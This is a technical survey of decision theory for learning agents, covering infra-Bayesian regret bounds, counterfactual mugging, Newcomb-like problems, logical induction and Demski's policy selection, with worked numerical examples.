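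The agent can also supply the noise by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended. Filan at first doubted that this would help, because the agent's random choices in front of an empty box would not show what it would do in front of a full one. Kosoy explained that in the agent's model, the predictor guesses the intended action, a biased coin determines whether to reverse the guessed action, and the contents of B depend on the result. If the predictor wrongly guesses that the agent intends to take both boxes, the coin will sometimes reverse the guess, and B will be full. The agent will then intend to take only B, which shows that the guess was wrong.

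Kosoy called this solution "a little hacky", though she noted that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway. A second solution uses infinitesimal probabilities for situations that never arise, but it makes the mathematics much more complicated.

One could also decide that agents needn't succeed at such problems. Somebody can always invent an environment that punishes a particular kind of agent, so every decision theory needs some standard for which problems are fair. Yudkowsky proposed that in a fair problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Kosoy suggested adding that an environment may not punish an agent for choices in situations with zero probability, but she was not sure this was the right standard.

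There is some reason to accept it for a learner. An agent that has only ever seen B empty has no record of how it behaves when B is full. To make the box fill, it would have to change an intention it has never acted on, and that change would not appear in its history of actions and observations.

### Learning to pay from repeated encounters

In 2019, before the Nirvana trick, Kosoy argued in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019) that experience could not teach an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Decision theorists usually assume that the agent already knows how the predictor works, but a realistic agent has to learn this. None of the hypotheses she was considering let the predictor's payment on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails. She suggested letting the agent precommit, so that it could observe that the predictor pays agents that have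 promised to pay.

By 2021, Kosoy had a more general answer. She told Filan that an agent's reward will converge to that of the best policy chosen in advance if the agent repeatedly faces the same finite, pseudocausal problem and its prior includes the right hypothesis about the predictor. Such an agent does not need a separate way to commit itself to that policy.

For example, suppose an agent faces counterfactual mugging every round and considers two laws. Under one, the predictor behaves as described, and an agent that knew this could guarantee $45 per round by always paying. Under the other, a cheat asks for $10 on tails and gives nothing on heads, so the most an agent can guarantee is zero, by always refusing. The agent can pay every request until the coin first lands heads. If it then receives $100, it keeps paying, and otherwise it refuses from then on.

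If the law with the cheat is true, this test costs $10 on average, because the agent expects one tails before the first heads. If the predictor is genuine, Murphy cannot mislead the agent by holding back the first $100, because it would have to predict "refuse" before the coin lands. Half the time the coin would then land tails, and the agent would falsify the prediction. The agent's average regret therefore tends to zero under both laws.

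The agent learns in this way because it compares what the laws guarantee, and it can ignore a correlation that guarantees little. Kosoy illustrated this with a repeated version of XOR blackmail. A blackmailer can foresee whether the agent's house will have termites and whether the agent would pay. It sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true. Suppose termites appear 1 per cent of the time and cost $1,000,000.

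An agent that always pays will never see termites after paying, so it may consider the law "if I pay, there will be no termites". But this law doesn't guarantee that a letter will arrive. Murphy could send termites and no letter every round, so the agent can't guarantee anything better than a loss of $1,000,000 under this law. Under another law, termites appear 1 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. The agent can then limit its average loss to $10,000 by refusing every demand. A payer would receive a letter in the 99 per cent of rounds without termites and lose another $990 on average. To have vanishing regret under both laws, the agent has to refuse almost always.

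Kosoy also argued that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm will come to take one box, because it gets more money when it does. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a result that seems to conflict with this. They showed that a learner that chooses actions by estimating the value of each one can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy.

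The two claims are about different predictors. If the predictor foresees the actual choice, including the result of any randomising, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone, so the learner gets a higher average payoff from one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues' predictor reads only the probability p of one-boxing. If it is perfectly accurate and p is 0.9, the opaque box is full in 90 per cent of rounds, whatever the agent then chooses. The agent averages $9 when it takes one box and $10 when it takes both. If p is 0.1, the averages are $1 and $2.

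Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1 at every value of p. A learner that follows this comparison will lower p, and its average reward will fall from nearly $10 to about $1. To find the better policy, it has to compare periods when it used different values of p. Kosoy granted in her comments that a predictor that responds to probabilities is hard to discover from experience. She thought a law could describe the predictor but would be complicated and slow to learn.

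### When the agent can outthink the predictor

A predictor may also be much weaker than the agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do. Once it knows the prediction, it seems to have no reason not to take both boxes. But if the predictor can foresee this choice, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent ends up with less money than a simpler, less powerful one that always takes only the opaque box.

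In the same comment thread, the researcher Abram Demski asked Kosoy what her agent would do if it faced this problem repeatedly. She answered that the agent will converge to taking one box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Such a predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent can learn that taking one box for long enough makes the predictor fill that box. She said the agent will instead converge to taking both boxes if the predictor analyses only the agent's source code.

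Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000, the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. An agent that always takes only the opaque box earns $1,000,000 per round after the first. If it takes both boxes once, it gains an extra $1,000 in that round but finds the opaque box empty in the next. If the predictor instead reads only the agent's source code, the agent never sees its choices affect the opaque box, and it gets $1,000 more every time it takes both.

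The agent learns an ordinary causal fact about the future from the copying predictor. Demski objected that this gives the wrong answer when the agent cares little about the future. If encounters are so far apart that the agent values the next $1,000,000 at less than $1,000 today, it will take both boxes every time, yet it would prefer to be an agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy replied that such an agent prefers the short-term gain, so it should take both, although it would gladly make a commitment that the predictor could see. She added that an agent that starts out ignorant must care about the distant future, or it would have no time to learn.

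Demski also pointed out that in its last encounter, an agent has no future reward to protect. This matters little with the copying predictor. The agent takes both boxes in the final round, but it has reason to take only one in the round before, so that the last box will be full. But a predictor that foresees the final choice leaves the last box empty whatever the agent does earlier, so the agent has no reason to take one box in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning can extend back through many rounds.

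Kosoy doubted that a predictor that reads only source code is a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming that it defects because it knows the other player will. That program predicts nothing, and a very weak predictor may not be much different.

Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but thought there were intermediate cases. A slow predictor can follow the early part of an agent's reasoning even if it can't follow all of it. It may therefore be able to predict an agent that settles on one box after little computation, but not one that thinks for longer. Demski suggested that an agent could learn to decide early by practising on smaller versions of the problem.

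Kosoy then described how an agent could learn this in her framework. She recast the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the predictor cooperates if it expects the agent to cooperate. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and simulates what the agent will do. The simulation succeeds only if the agent runs no programs that require too much computation for the predictor to run. If the simulation fails, the predictor may defect. The agent can learn the law that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate. As long as the agent can't exploit the predictor, this law offers the best payoff available, so the agent will converge to cooperating. It thereby learns from experience to limit its own computation, because the predictor can respond to what the agent computes as well as to what it does.

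### Traps and binding commitments

All of these agents learn by trying something, seeing what happens and changing course if necessary. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes an example where this doesn't work. In one world, an agent receives a reward of 1 in every round if it takes action 1 in the first round, and 0 in every round if it takes action 2. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. In both worlds, the agent's actions after the first round have no effect on its reward.

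Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability q. Its average regret is 1 − q in the world where action 1 is right, and q in the other. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, however long the horizon. The two worlds therefore do not form a learnable class. Using laws instead of worlds does not help, because each of these worlds is already a law that leaves Murphy no choice. As Matolcsi notes, neither the classical nor the infra-Bayesian theory explains well what an agent should do when there may be traps.

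Filan asked about a person who adopts infra-Bayesianism in middle age. Kosoy replied that learning guarantees usually assume the person can recover from earlier mistakes. If someone has already done something irreversible, they can have the usual guarantee from then on, but it covers only what they can still achieve.

A binding commitment can be a trap of this kind. Suppose that before it meets any predictor, an agent must bind itself permanently either to pay or to refuse. In one world, it will face the usual predictor every round, so paying is worth $45 per round and refusing is worth nothing. In the other, it will face the contrary predictor, which pays $100 to agents that would refuse. If the agent binds itself to pay with probability s, its average regret is 45(1 − s) in the first world and 100s in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest when s is about 0.31, which leaves a regret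 of about $31 per round in both worlds, however long it lives. No policy has vanishing regret in both worlds, so the theory gives no learning guarantee for either commitment.

This argument depends on the commitment being permanent and unconditional. If the agent binds itself to pay for only 100 rounds, it can lose at most $10,000 in the contrary world, which averages one cent per round over a million rounds. When Demski worried that an agent might ruin itself with foolish early commitments, Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire after a finite time, and that traps in the environment were a separate problem. But an agent whose commitments expire would miss out if a predictor rewards only agents that can never back out.

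Choosing a whole policy in advance does not by itself create a trap, because the agent can choose a policy under which it tries paying, watches what happens and then does whatever has worked better. The agent in the example can't do this because it has only two policies to choose from, and neither depends on the evidence.

The stakes must also last. If the agent meets only one predictor in its life, the wrong choice costs at most $100, which becomes negligible per round as the horizon grows. Regret then tends to zero whether the agent pays or refuses, so it again gives the agent no reason to prefer either policy. Regret therefore can't settle the original, one-off version of counterfactual mugging. If a one-time commitment instead has lasting consequences, there may be no policy with vanishing regret.

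An agent that can first deal with predictors, or watch them deal with others, can learn which world it is in before it commits. But an agent often has to commit without this evidence, because the predictor examines it before it can gather any.

Finally, the agent has to treat both worlds as possible. If it is certain that there are no contrary predictors, binding itself to pay leaves it with no regret under its only hypothesis, but it has assumed the answer. An agent that gives each world a weight can still rank the two commitments, and it again favors paying when the weight on the usual predictor exceeds about 0.69. That choice may be reasonable, but its quality depends entirely on the weights, which later experience can no longer correct.

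### A cautious agent that does not check

Aryal and colleagues tested how infra-Bayesian agents behave when exploration is dangerous. In the adversarial bandit described earlier, their agent always played the arm with the better guarantee. Given the two arms' ranges, it can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step, whereas an agent that always plays the other arm can fall short by up to 0.5. Either agent's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

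The comparison favours infra-Bayesianism less than it may appear to, because each classical agent started out certain that the probabilities were at one particular corner of the ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent, but argue that only the Bayesian needs to choose a prior.

The trap bandit gives the agent more to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the arm with the 0.7 probability has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives the reward of 1 more often, but not to whether the world is risky, so it plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability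 to the world being risky. Some are greedy and take the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
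| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

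In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues attribute this to the agent remaining uncertain about the risk in a relatively safe setting.

The figures in the table also suggest that the agent found out little, although Aryal and colleagues do not report this. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means about 99 such pulls. The 95th percentile of 40 would be 100 pulls, which suggests that each run lasted 100 steps. In a typical safe run, then, the agent pulled the better arm about once and almost never found out that it was safe.

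The regrets in risky worlds fit this reading. Most are multiples of 9.6, the average loss from one pull of the trapped arm if it had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.4). At that rate, one harmless pull is almost no evidence of safety. Even 100 harmless pulls in a row would happen about 37 per cent of the time in a risky world. The agent learned which arm gave rewards more often, but used this knowledge to avoid that arm.

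The wrong prior was also extreme, since it gave a risky world a 1 per cent chance when the world was risky 99 per cent of the time. When the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the higher-reward arm is a bad bet for any Bayesian who gives a risky world more than a 4 per cent chance, leaving aside what they might learn from a pull. A Bayesian who began at 10 per cent would therefore also have started out cautious, without knowing that most worlds were risky.

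The infra-Bayesian agent had no reason to check for safety, because it pooled the safe and risky hypotheses without weights. Its worst case was always a risky world, so doing better in a safe world did not improve its worst-case result. An agent that sought vanishing regret under both hypotheses would check for safety, given enough time. It could pull the higher-reward arm up to 460 times and stop at the first catastrophe. In a risky world, it would miss the danger about 1 per cent of the time and lose about 950 in reward on average from the test. Over a million rounds, that loss is about 0.001 per round, compared with the 0.4 per round it would gain in a safe world.

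This test is tolerable because the agent can still earn rewards after a loss of 1,000. If a catastrophe ended all future reward, the arm would be a trap in the strict sense. The same test would then cause that catastrophe in about 99 per cent of risky worlds, however long the agent might otherwise have kept earning rewards.

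## Committing before the mathematics is known

Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant decimal digit of π instead of a fair coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on an odd digit. Unlike the result of a coin flip, the agent can calculate this digit if it thinks for long enough. Once it knows that the digit is odd, it has the same reason to refuse as an agent that has seen the coin land tails. To gain from committing, it has to choose its policy before it has calculated too much.

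### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of "1 + 1 = 2".

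*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a weaker requirement, which it describes using a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the sentence on that day. Every day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. A trader can use any strategy computable in time polynomial in n, as long as its orders change continuously with the prices.

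A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one.

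This requirement means that, for digits that are hard to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as the digits get more distant, unless some efficient method can pick out the digits that are more likely to be 7s. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each digit and gain about 10 cents per share on average. For the same reason, the price of "this digit is odd" approaches 50 cents. Each individual price moves to $0 or $1 once the market has had time to settle the question.

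Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so in the first few days the price of an odd digit could be almost anything.

### Why the agent cannot go back to its prior

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant explains why an agent that uses a logical inductor does not become updateless. In his example, the agent chooses between $5 and $10 and knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know b, but can work out what the agent would do for either value. When b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would take the $5 if b were 0.

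Say the reward is $1,000. Before an agent learns b, its best plan is to take the $5 if b is 0 and the $10 if b is 1, which is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 1,010 = $507.50. Always taking the $10 is worth only $10. But if the agent sees that b is 0, the prediction no longer affects its payoff, and if it sees that b is 1, it can't control what it would have done if b were 0. So it learns to take the $10 almost every time. Garrabrant compares the better plan to keeping a secret. People with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have one.

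A Bayesian could solve the problem by returning to its prior and choosing a response to each value of b. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its current prices come from trading rather than from conditioning one original distribution.

Garrabrant tried to supply the missing prior with a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems and has a proper probability distribution at every stage. It can learn about arithmetic by conditioning on theorems, so the agent could perhaps choose its policy with the unconditioned distribution. The attempt failed because this distribution is uncertain about which axioms hold, but not about what a particular computation will output. A short program generates the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. After enough digits, a powerful universal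 inductor therefore expects the true ones to follow, even without being given any arithmetic. It assigns almost no probability to a distant digit being different, so the agent can't use that digit as a coin flip.

### Letting early beliefs choose a program

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the inductor's own early prices as a substitute for a prior. On problem number n, the agent does the following:

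1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski gives log n as an example. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that will eventually run for a million steps pauses after about 20.
2. It uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of each program on a list. Every program takes a later set of prices as its input and returns an action.
3. It selects the program with the highest estimate. On occasional exploration rounds, it selects one at random instead.
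4. It runs the inductor up to step n, gives the resulting prices to the selected program, and takes the action that the program returns.

In symbols, with m = f(n), the agent selects the program p that maximises

E\_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent uses p on problem x],

where E\_m is the expectation according to the prices at step m, and U(x) is the utility the agent gets on problem x. The formula has x in place of n because n may be too large for the early market to have traded any sentences about it. The agent therefore estimates how well each program does on a problem of about this size, and leaves the program to deal with the details.

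The agent explores because it would otherwise have no evidence about programs it never uses. A rich trader could bet that such a program would be disastrous, and the bet would be void every time the agent chose something else. The exploration rounds look random to the early market, but a predictor that runs for longer can foresee them, so the agent also learns how predictors respond to each program. The list of programs has to grow slowly because the highest of many poor estimates is usually too high. If it grows slowly enough, traders have time to profit by betting against the programs with the highest estimates, which corrects those estimates.

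If a digit of π replaces the coin, the early market prices an odd digit at about 50 cents. A program that pays regardless of the later prices is worth $45, and one that refuses if the digit is odd is worth nothing, so the agent selects the first. By step n the agent may know that the digit is odd, but the program pays anyway. The program can still use the later prices for other purposes, such as checking whether the stranger asking for $10 is really the predictor.

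Policy selection also deals with Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses between one box and two. The agent selects a program at step f(n), when it doesn't yet know the prediction. If the predictor runs for g(n) steps and f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce this selection and respond to it, so the agent selects a program that takes one box. Unlike the agent in Kosoy's first answer to this problem, Demski's agent takes one box even when the predictor only analyses how the agent selects its program.

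The method depends on the agent not yet knowing the relevant fact, as another of Demski's examples shows. A designer wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs the agent's code only after checking that the agent will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will select a program that plants flowers if it doesn't yet know whether it exists, but has no reason to if its axioms or sensory data already imply that it does.

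### How early to choose

If the agent can calculate the digit within f(n) steps, policy selection doesn't help, because the early market already reflects the outcome. A slower-growing f avoids this for more digits but leaves the agent less time to form sensible beliefs.

| f(n) | Early steps when n is 1,000,000 | Value of n at which the agent gets 1,000 early steps |
|---|---|---|
| √n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
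| log₂ n | About 20 | About 10³⁰¹ |
| log₂ log₂ n | About 4 | 2 to the power of about 10³⁰¹ |

Suppose n is a million and the digit takes 100 steps to calculate. With f(n) = √n, the agent selects a program after 1,000 steps, when it already knows the digit. With f(n) = log₂ n, it selects after about 20 steps, before it knows the digit. If the digit takes only 10 steps, the agent needs a slower-growing function such as log₂ log₂ n to select before it knows the digit, and that leaves it only about four steps of trading. By then it may not know what a predictor is, or that paying one is ever worthwhile. Its choices improve as n grows, but even at n = 10³⁰¹ it has only about 10 steps.

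Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay on easier digits has to take stranger possibilities seriously. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide what to do as soon as it finds one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the stage at f(n) should choose. Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had tried some such layers, which protect better against learning too much but give more power to a very early and foolish stage.

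An agent that relies on proofs instead of prices may have no suitable moment to commit. A comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post in which Demski outlined the same two stages, considers such an agent in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. The comment argues that a point meeting both conditions is very unlikely to exist. A logical inductor probably does have such a point, because it can learn from experience to trust a reasoner whose soundness it can't prove.

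Even with a good f, the agent can't keep thinking about which program to use, because its choice is locked in, as Demski notes. The chosen program may be clever enough to copy a better one that it discovers later, but nothing guarantees this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own way of making decisions over time.

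### A bridge the agent learns not to cross

Changing f does not help with the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 if it stays on its side of a bridge and 10 if it crosses. But if the agent crosses on an exploration round, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross on all rounds except exploration rounds.

Demski sketches an argument that the agent will stop crossing. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". Suppose the agent has a proof of C by step f(n). It then expects to do better by staying, so its preferred program stays. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent has a proof of C, then C is true.

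The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that C is true if C is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system of axioms that proves a statement is true if provable also proves the statement. The agent therefore proves C and stays away from the bridge except when it explores. This makes C true, although the agent would have got 10 by crossing on any round when it wasn't exploring. A slower f only delays the proof.

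Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it, and suggested considering a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth who wants to cross. Demski replied that if the market accepts proved statements immediately, the proof would ruin this trader. If prices only move quickly towards what has been proved, the argument might fail.

### The same choice with a credal set

Demski's agent has a single price for every sentence, but a worst-case agent may only have a range. The calculation in this part is original, not a published result. Let q be the highest chance of an odd digit that the agent's credal set allows, and assume that the predictor is always right. If the agent pays, its worst-case reward is

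100(1 − q) − 10q = 100 − 110q

dollars. Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays only if q is below 10/11, or about 0.909. Randomising doesn't help. If the predictor's payment is proportional to the agent's probability of paying, the worst-case value is that probability times 100 − 110q, which has the same sign.

| What the agent knows about the digit | Highest chance that it is odd | Guarantee from paying | Choice |
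|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −$10 | Refuse |
| Very little | 0.95 | −$4.50 | Refuse |
| How often earlier digits are odd, roughly | 0.65 | $28.50 | Pay |
| That odd and even are equally likely | 0.5 | $45 | Pay |
| That it is odd | 1 | −$10 | Refuse |

The agent therefore pays only at a stage between deep ignorance and knowledge. An agent with precise probabilities also refuses once it knows the digit is odd, but ignorance doesn't lead it to refuse in the same way. If it treats odd and even alike from the start, it gives each a probability of one half and is willing to pay before calculating anything. Committing as early as possible is worse for the worst-case agent. If it fixes its whole policy when q is 0.95, it plans to refuse, and the infra-Bayesian update keeps it to that plan even if it later learns enough to bring q down to 0.65.

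The window is also narrower if the agent uses the Nirvana trick and lets Murphy choose the prediction. Suppose the credal set includes a distribution under which the digit is certainly even. Murphy can pick that distribution and falsely predict that the agent would refuse. Nobody then asks the agent for money, so it cannot prove the prediction false by paying, and it receives nothing. Paying is therefore worth no more than refusing. To prefer paying, the agent must know that the chance of an odd digit is above zero and below 10/11.

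The agent can narrow the range by counting how many earlier digits are odd, since these digits are much easier to calculate. Suppose it treats the digits as independent draws with the same unknown chance of being odd, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to find a range for this chance with 99 per cent confidence. Of the first 16 decimal digits of π, 11 are odd, and the range still extends to 1. Of the first 100, 49 are odd, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.65, and the agent pays even though it still doesn't know whether the distant digit is odd.

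Counting only helps if the agent has some reason to think that the distant digit resembles the earlier ones. If its credal set lets Murphy choose each digit separately, then a hundred digits, or a million, leave q where it was. As in the bandit problem, the agent can get round this by giving weights to laws. Suppose that under one law the chance of an odd digit is between 0.35 and 0.65, and under another it can be anything. If the first law has weight w, paying is worth

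28.5w − 10(1 − w),

which is positive when w is above about 0.26. An agent with such a prior is willing to pay before it has counted any digits, so for this agent the window opens at the start. It then depends on a precise weight that it chose when it knew almost nothing about π.

Statistics are less useful for a question that doesn't belong to a long series of similar ones, so an agent that stakes money on a single conjecture may have nothing to count. Its range of probabilities could stay wide until it finds a proof, and the window might never open. In some cases, the predictor could open the window by tossing a fair coin to decide whether a true or a false conjecture loses. If the agent commits before it sees the toss, its chance of losing is exactly one half under every distribution in its credal set, but the uncertainty that makes paying worthwhile then comes from the coin rather than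 the mathematics.

### What the predictor imagines

The agent can count digits safely only if the predictor's reward doesn't depend on what the agent would have done had those digits been different. Appel gives this condition in *Doubts about Updatelessness*, using an example with two bits. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75 per cent of the time. The predictor mugs the agent on the second bit, asking for $1 if the bit is 0, and paying $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid on 0.

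An agent that always pays gets ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50 on average. Suppose it looks at the first bit before choosing. If that bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so the agent refuses. Its average rises to $0.625. But this works only if the predictor keeps the first bit as it really is when it imagines a different second bit. If the first bit also changes in the imagined case, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

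Appel concludes that an agent should learn everything that the predictor's "what if" leaves unchanged, and only then select a policy. The first 100 digits of π would normally qualify, because a predictor can imagine a different distant digit without changing them. Appel assumes ordinary probabilities, under which free information never lowers the expected value of the best plan. A worst-case agent would also need an update rule that keeps it to its plan.

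Appel also doubts that there is always a fact about what the agent would do if a digit were different. Suppose an agent uses a universal inductor that already knows the distant digit, and faces the same stakes of $2 and $1. If the digit wins, a policy of paying costs the agent almost nothing, since it doesn't expect to be asked to pay. If the digit loses, the agent refuses. If the predictor takes the agent's beliefs as they are, the agent collects $2 whenever the digit wins and never pays.

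One could object that the agent would not know the real digit in the predictor's imagined world. Its own calculation would give the false digit there, so it would believe it had lost and refuse. Appel answers that nobody can change the calculation in isolation. The inductor's traders compute π in many ways, including random sampling, encrypted programs, and programs that check their own work for errors. To change one digit consistently, a predictor has to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

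The predictor could instead alter only the calculations it recognises. Appel compares two inductors in a case where the real digit wins. The first relies mostly on traders whose methods the predictor can't identify. When the predictor imagines a losing digit, this inductor still believes in the winning one, so it is willing to pay and earns the reward. The second relies on traders the predictor can identify and alter. It comes to believe in the losing digit, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The two inductors reason equally well, but the predictor rewards only the first, because of how its programs are written. This problem is unfair by Yudkowsky's standard, on which only the agent's actions should affect the outcome.

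The objection has less force against an agent that commits while it is still uncertain. If the agent has selected a program that pays regardless of later prices, the predictor can read this from the program and doesn't have to imagine different mathematics. Appel accepts that policy selection handles cases like this, though without a principled basis. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) returns to the problem with an algorithm meant to bring updateless decision theory closer to what a bounded agent can compute. The algorithm separates observations the agent can plan for from those it can't. Appel wanted an agent that could react freely to observations it couldn't plan for, but would never do worse than if it had committed to an action using only those it could.

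### Putting computations inside the hypothesis

The credal set for the digit of π covers a mathematical fact, while those in earlier sections covered what an environment might do. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (late 2021) proposed a theory in which a single hypothesis covers both. In simplified form, a hypothesis is a credal set over pairs (γ, φ), where γ lists the output of every program the agent might consider and φ is a physical state of the universe. One program might calculate the parity of the distant digit. Some distributions in the set would make "odd" more likely and others "even", and each would also describe how the physical world, including any predictor, depends on the answer.

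The agent has access to a computer. If it runs a program, the output it observes must match the output listed in γ. The agent can therefore plan for the result of a calculation as it would for any other observation, and its policy can say in advance what to do if the computer reports an odd digit. The agent in the first section, which counted balls in an urn, lacked this ability and so could not use the result of a formula that it finished calculating later.

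Kosoy and Appel also want to know which programs the universe is running, since a predictor may be running the agent's own code. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view that something exists if the universe carries out the right computation somewhere. To find these computations, Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform. Roughly, it checks how far the outputs of programs could be changed without contradicting what the physical state reveals.

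Suppose that a lamp is red with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability on red and 0.2 on not red, so the lamp's behaviour is compatible with up to a 50 per cent chance that the program isn't running. If the lamp were always red for one output and never red for the other, the program would certainly be running. The transform can never show that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal that it is. The transform also needs a credal set, because if the agent had a precise probability for every output, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running.

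When the agent compares policies, it takes responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe really runs its code at every earlier point in that history and its computer is working correctly. Under updateless decision theory, it would instead suppose that its code follows a given policy on every possible input. Kosoy and Appel reject this because the agent would then be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

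This rule seems relevant to Appel's doubts, although Kosoy and Appel do not discuss the case. Suppose an agent has calculated that the digit is even, and the predictor simulates a copy whose computer outputs an odd one. The copy's computer is not working correctly, so the agent would not count the copy's choice as its own. If the predictor instead simulates the agent before it has calculated the digit, the copy has no false result in its memory, and the agent could count the copy's choice. Kosoy and Appel call the rule tentative. Their one result in its favour is that the agent's evaluation of a policy does not depend on what the policy does on impossible inputs, such as a memory of an action it would never have taken.

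The theory is much less informative about agents with limited computation. To show that very capable physicalist agents should exist, Kosoy and Appel suggest one that reads its own source code and searches through every policy. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so 2¹⁰²³ (about 10³⁰⁸) deterministic policies. An agent that can search all of these could easily calculate a great many digits of π along the way. Programs it runs on its computer count as observations, but the work of choosing its policy does not. The agent also starts with a credal set over γ, and the theory doesn't specify how wide that set should be for an agent that has done little mathematics.

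Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds. They expected that an agent could achieve low regret if an experiment can reveal the true hypothesis with little loss. They also left open how hard the bridge transform is to compute, and how a physicalist agent would behave with a prior that a bounded agent could use. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly been working on regret bounds for bandits and had not made much progress on these problems.

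## The argument that a bounded agent cannot commit to everything in advance

Demski's two-stage agent has to choose its program while its beliefs are still poor, because later it would know too much. In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued that every agent faces some version of this problem and must trade the benefits of learning against the benefits of commitment. Appel reached a related conclusion the same year by counting the policies and environments that an updateless agent would have to consider. Neither of them set the argument out as a list of premises, but their points combine as follows:

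1. An agent that commits to everything fixes its response to every possible history and to every result it might compute.
2. An agent with limited computation cannot compare all the policies that do this.
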